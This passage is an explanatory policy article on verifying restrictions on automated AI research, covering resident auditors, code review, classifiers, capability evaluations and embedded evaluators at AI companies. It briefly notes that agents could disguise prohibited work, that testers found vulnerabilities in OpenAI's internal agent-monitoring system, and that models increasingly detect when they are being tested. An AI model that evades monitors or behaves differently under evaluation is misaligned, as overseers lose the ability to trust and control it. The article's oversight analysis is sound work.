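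Human auditors could work at the company full time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978, and Scher takes this as a model. A less intrusive option is to make companies keep records of meetings, code changes and computing jobs, and hand over selected ones on request, but he considers such records weaker evidence.

Scher also proposes reviewing the methods used in training runs on monitored clusters, perhaps only in runs above a certain size. A power meter can at best detect a training run, whereas the code would show how the run works. Such a review could catch a group that develops a method on a small hidden cluster and then needs a large cluster to use it. It would fail if the group also had a large hidden cluster.

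Classifiers could scan prompts, tool calls and outputs for signs that agents are doing prohibited research. Companies already run classifiers for other kinds of misuse, so adding AI research would be fairly easy. Proving to outsiders that the classifiers cover all inference would be much harder, and users or agents could disguise their work. METR reports that, in three weeks of testing, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents.

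Evaluators could also test models for unexplained capability gains. Under an agreement that stopped both research and growth in compute, any large gain would be suspicious. At an ordinary company, scores rise anyway, so evaluators would have to predict by how much. Scher acknowledges that researchers have no good basis for such predictions and that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. He therefore regards a surprising score as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

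He designed these mechanisms to enforce restrictions, not to measure progress. Where research is legal, a reviewer that flagged every new method would raise alerts constantly. It would also have to determine how much compute each method saved, by comparing how much the old and new methods need to reach the same result. The two approaches work well together because the comparison measures the effect of the changes found in the code.

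Scher is unsure how easily countries could verify restrictions on research. He thinks automated review of code and inference is the best approach for known companies, but hidden data centres are the hardest problem, especially once AI systems can do research without human experts. For a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, whose main data centres are publicly known, access is the more immediate obstacle.

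### Evaluators inside the companies

AI companies began to give outside evaluators internal access in the autumn of 2026. In September, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and Anthropic then named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement.

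Anthropic is creating three levels of access:

| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | No approval, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| 3, so far only METR | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as level 2 |

At the upper two levels, evaluators can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it hides. Both levels give evaluators much more than METR had when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. For that review, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk* lists a version of the report that included five passages missing from the public one, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. An evaluator who works alongside the staff can look for evidence that nobody thought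 to include in an answer.

METR still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. The exclusion of architecture matters most for measuring software progress, because changes in architecture have produced some of the largest efficiency gains. METR might be able to confirm that Anthropic needs a third as much compute as before to reach the same result without learning exactly why. METR could then measure the pace of progress, but it would have more difficulty judging whether the gains will continue.

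The companies still choose their evaluators. Anthropic pays Accenture for its work, and the two firms have run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which evaluators argue that nobody should evaluate a company while doing other significant business with it. That rule is sensible, particularly when the findings could affect the company's value.

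The group's small size is another problem. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replies that banks get whole teams of examiners and that six people cannot audit a leading AI company. Six people could probably still check one well-defined efficiency measurement, even if they couldn't follow all the research behind it.

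### Secrecy, gaming and thresholds

McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions by arguing that disclosure could help competitors go faster, and the same argument applies to these measures. A company can reduce this risk by publishing an index without the method behind it. OpenAI did this with its internal version of the Epoch index, which it said had risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. The number shows roughly how fast OpenAI's models are improving without showing rivals how to achieve the same gains.

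An index can still give away information. Pachocki acknowledges that the perplexity scores give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. The scores also show that OpenAI's pre-training improved a lot in 2026, which might encourage rivals to invest in pre-training. OpenAI decided that shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify revealing this. That weakens the case for keeping every such number secret, although Anthropic may have other reasons to wait. thezvi notes that legal restrictions following Anthropic's share sale last until 14 December.

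For more sensitive data, Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments, which could publish totals for the industry. But such totals could hide an acceleration at one company. Suppose five companies each improve their software 3x a year, and then one speeds up to 9x. The geometric mean rises only to about 3.7x, which an outsider could easily mistake for noise. To detect the acceleration, officials would need to see each company's figures.

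Companies can also game the metrics. They might understate automation to avoid regulation or exaggerate it to impress investors, and they can choose training data that resembles a test. Outside evaluators could make this harder by setting the tests and checking the logs themselves. Using several metrics would also help, since a company that relabelled internal inference as evaluation would still have to explain the rise in evaluation.

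Monitoring intrudes on researchers' privacy. Software that tracks their time may have to monitor their screens, and Scher warns that governments could misuse verification tools for surveillance, political repression or the suppression of legitimate research. Automated reviewers that pass only relevant findings to people would reduce the intrusion. Monitoring AI agents raises fewer legal and ethical objections than monitoring employees, and agents leave extensive logs. As agents do more of the research, inspectors may be able to learn more about it with less monitoring of employees.

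Deciding what to do with the numbers is harder. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, object that nobody knows which value of an automation metric signals excessive risk, and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said which values of its published metrics would trigger limits. Pachocki can't say which abilities will appear between scores of 0.68 and 0.70, and he admits that nobody could have predicted the earlier abilities from the scores.

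The companies describe their thresholds in words. Anthropic's threshold refers to two years of progress in one year. OpenAI's safety framework describes a "High" level of self-improvement as a gain over 2024 equivalent to giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. In an OpenAI poll reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers preferred its latest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a 2024 model. That suggests its models may fit the description, but a poll of 28 people is a weak basis for deciding whether they do.

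Bodkin and colleagues propose a test in which independent auditors would choose a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, work that depended on it would stop until they could. This gives a company a clear condition for pausing, but it doesn't measure speed. Researchers might understand every change and still be making progress twice as fast as before.

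A numerical limit could be useful even if nobody knows exactly where the danger begins. Developers could agree in advance that if an outside evaluator confirmed a certain efficiency gain at a fixed level of performance, they would have to show that their monitoring still works before continuing. The number would be partly arbitrary, but companies and regulators could revise it as they learned the effects of further gains.
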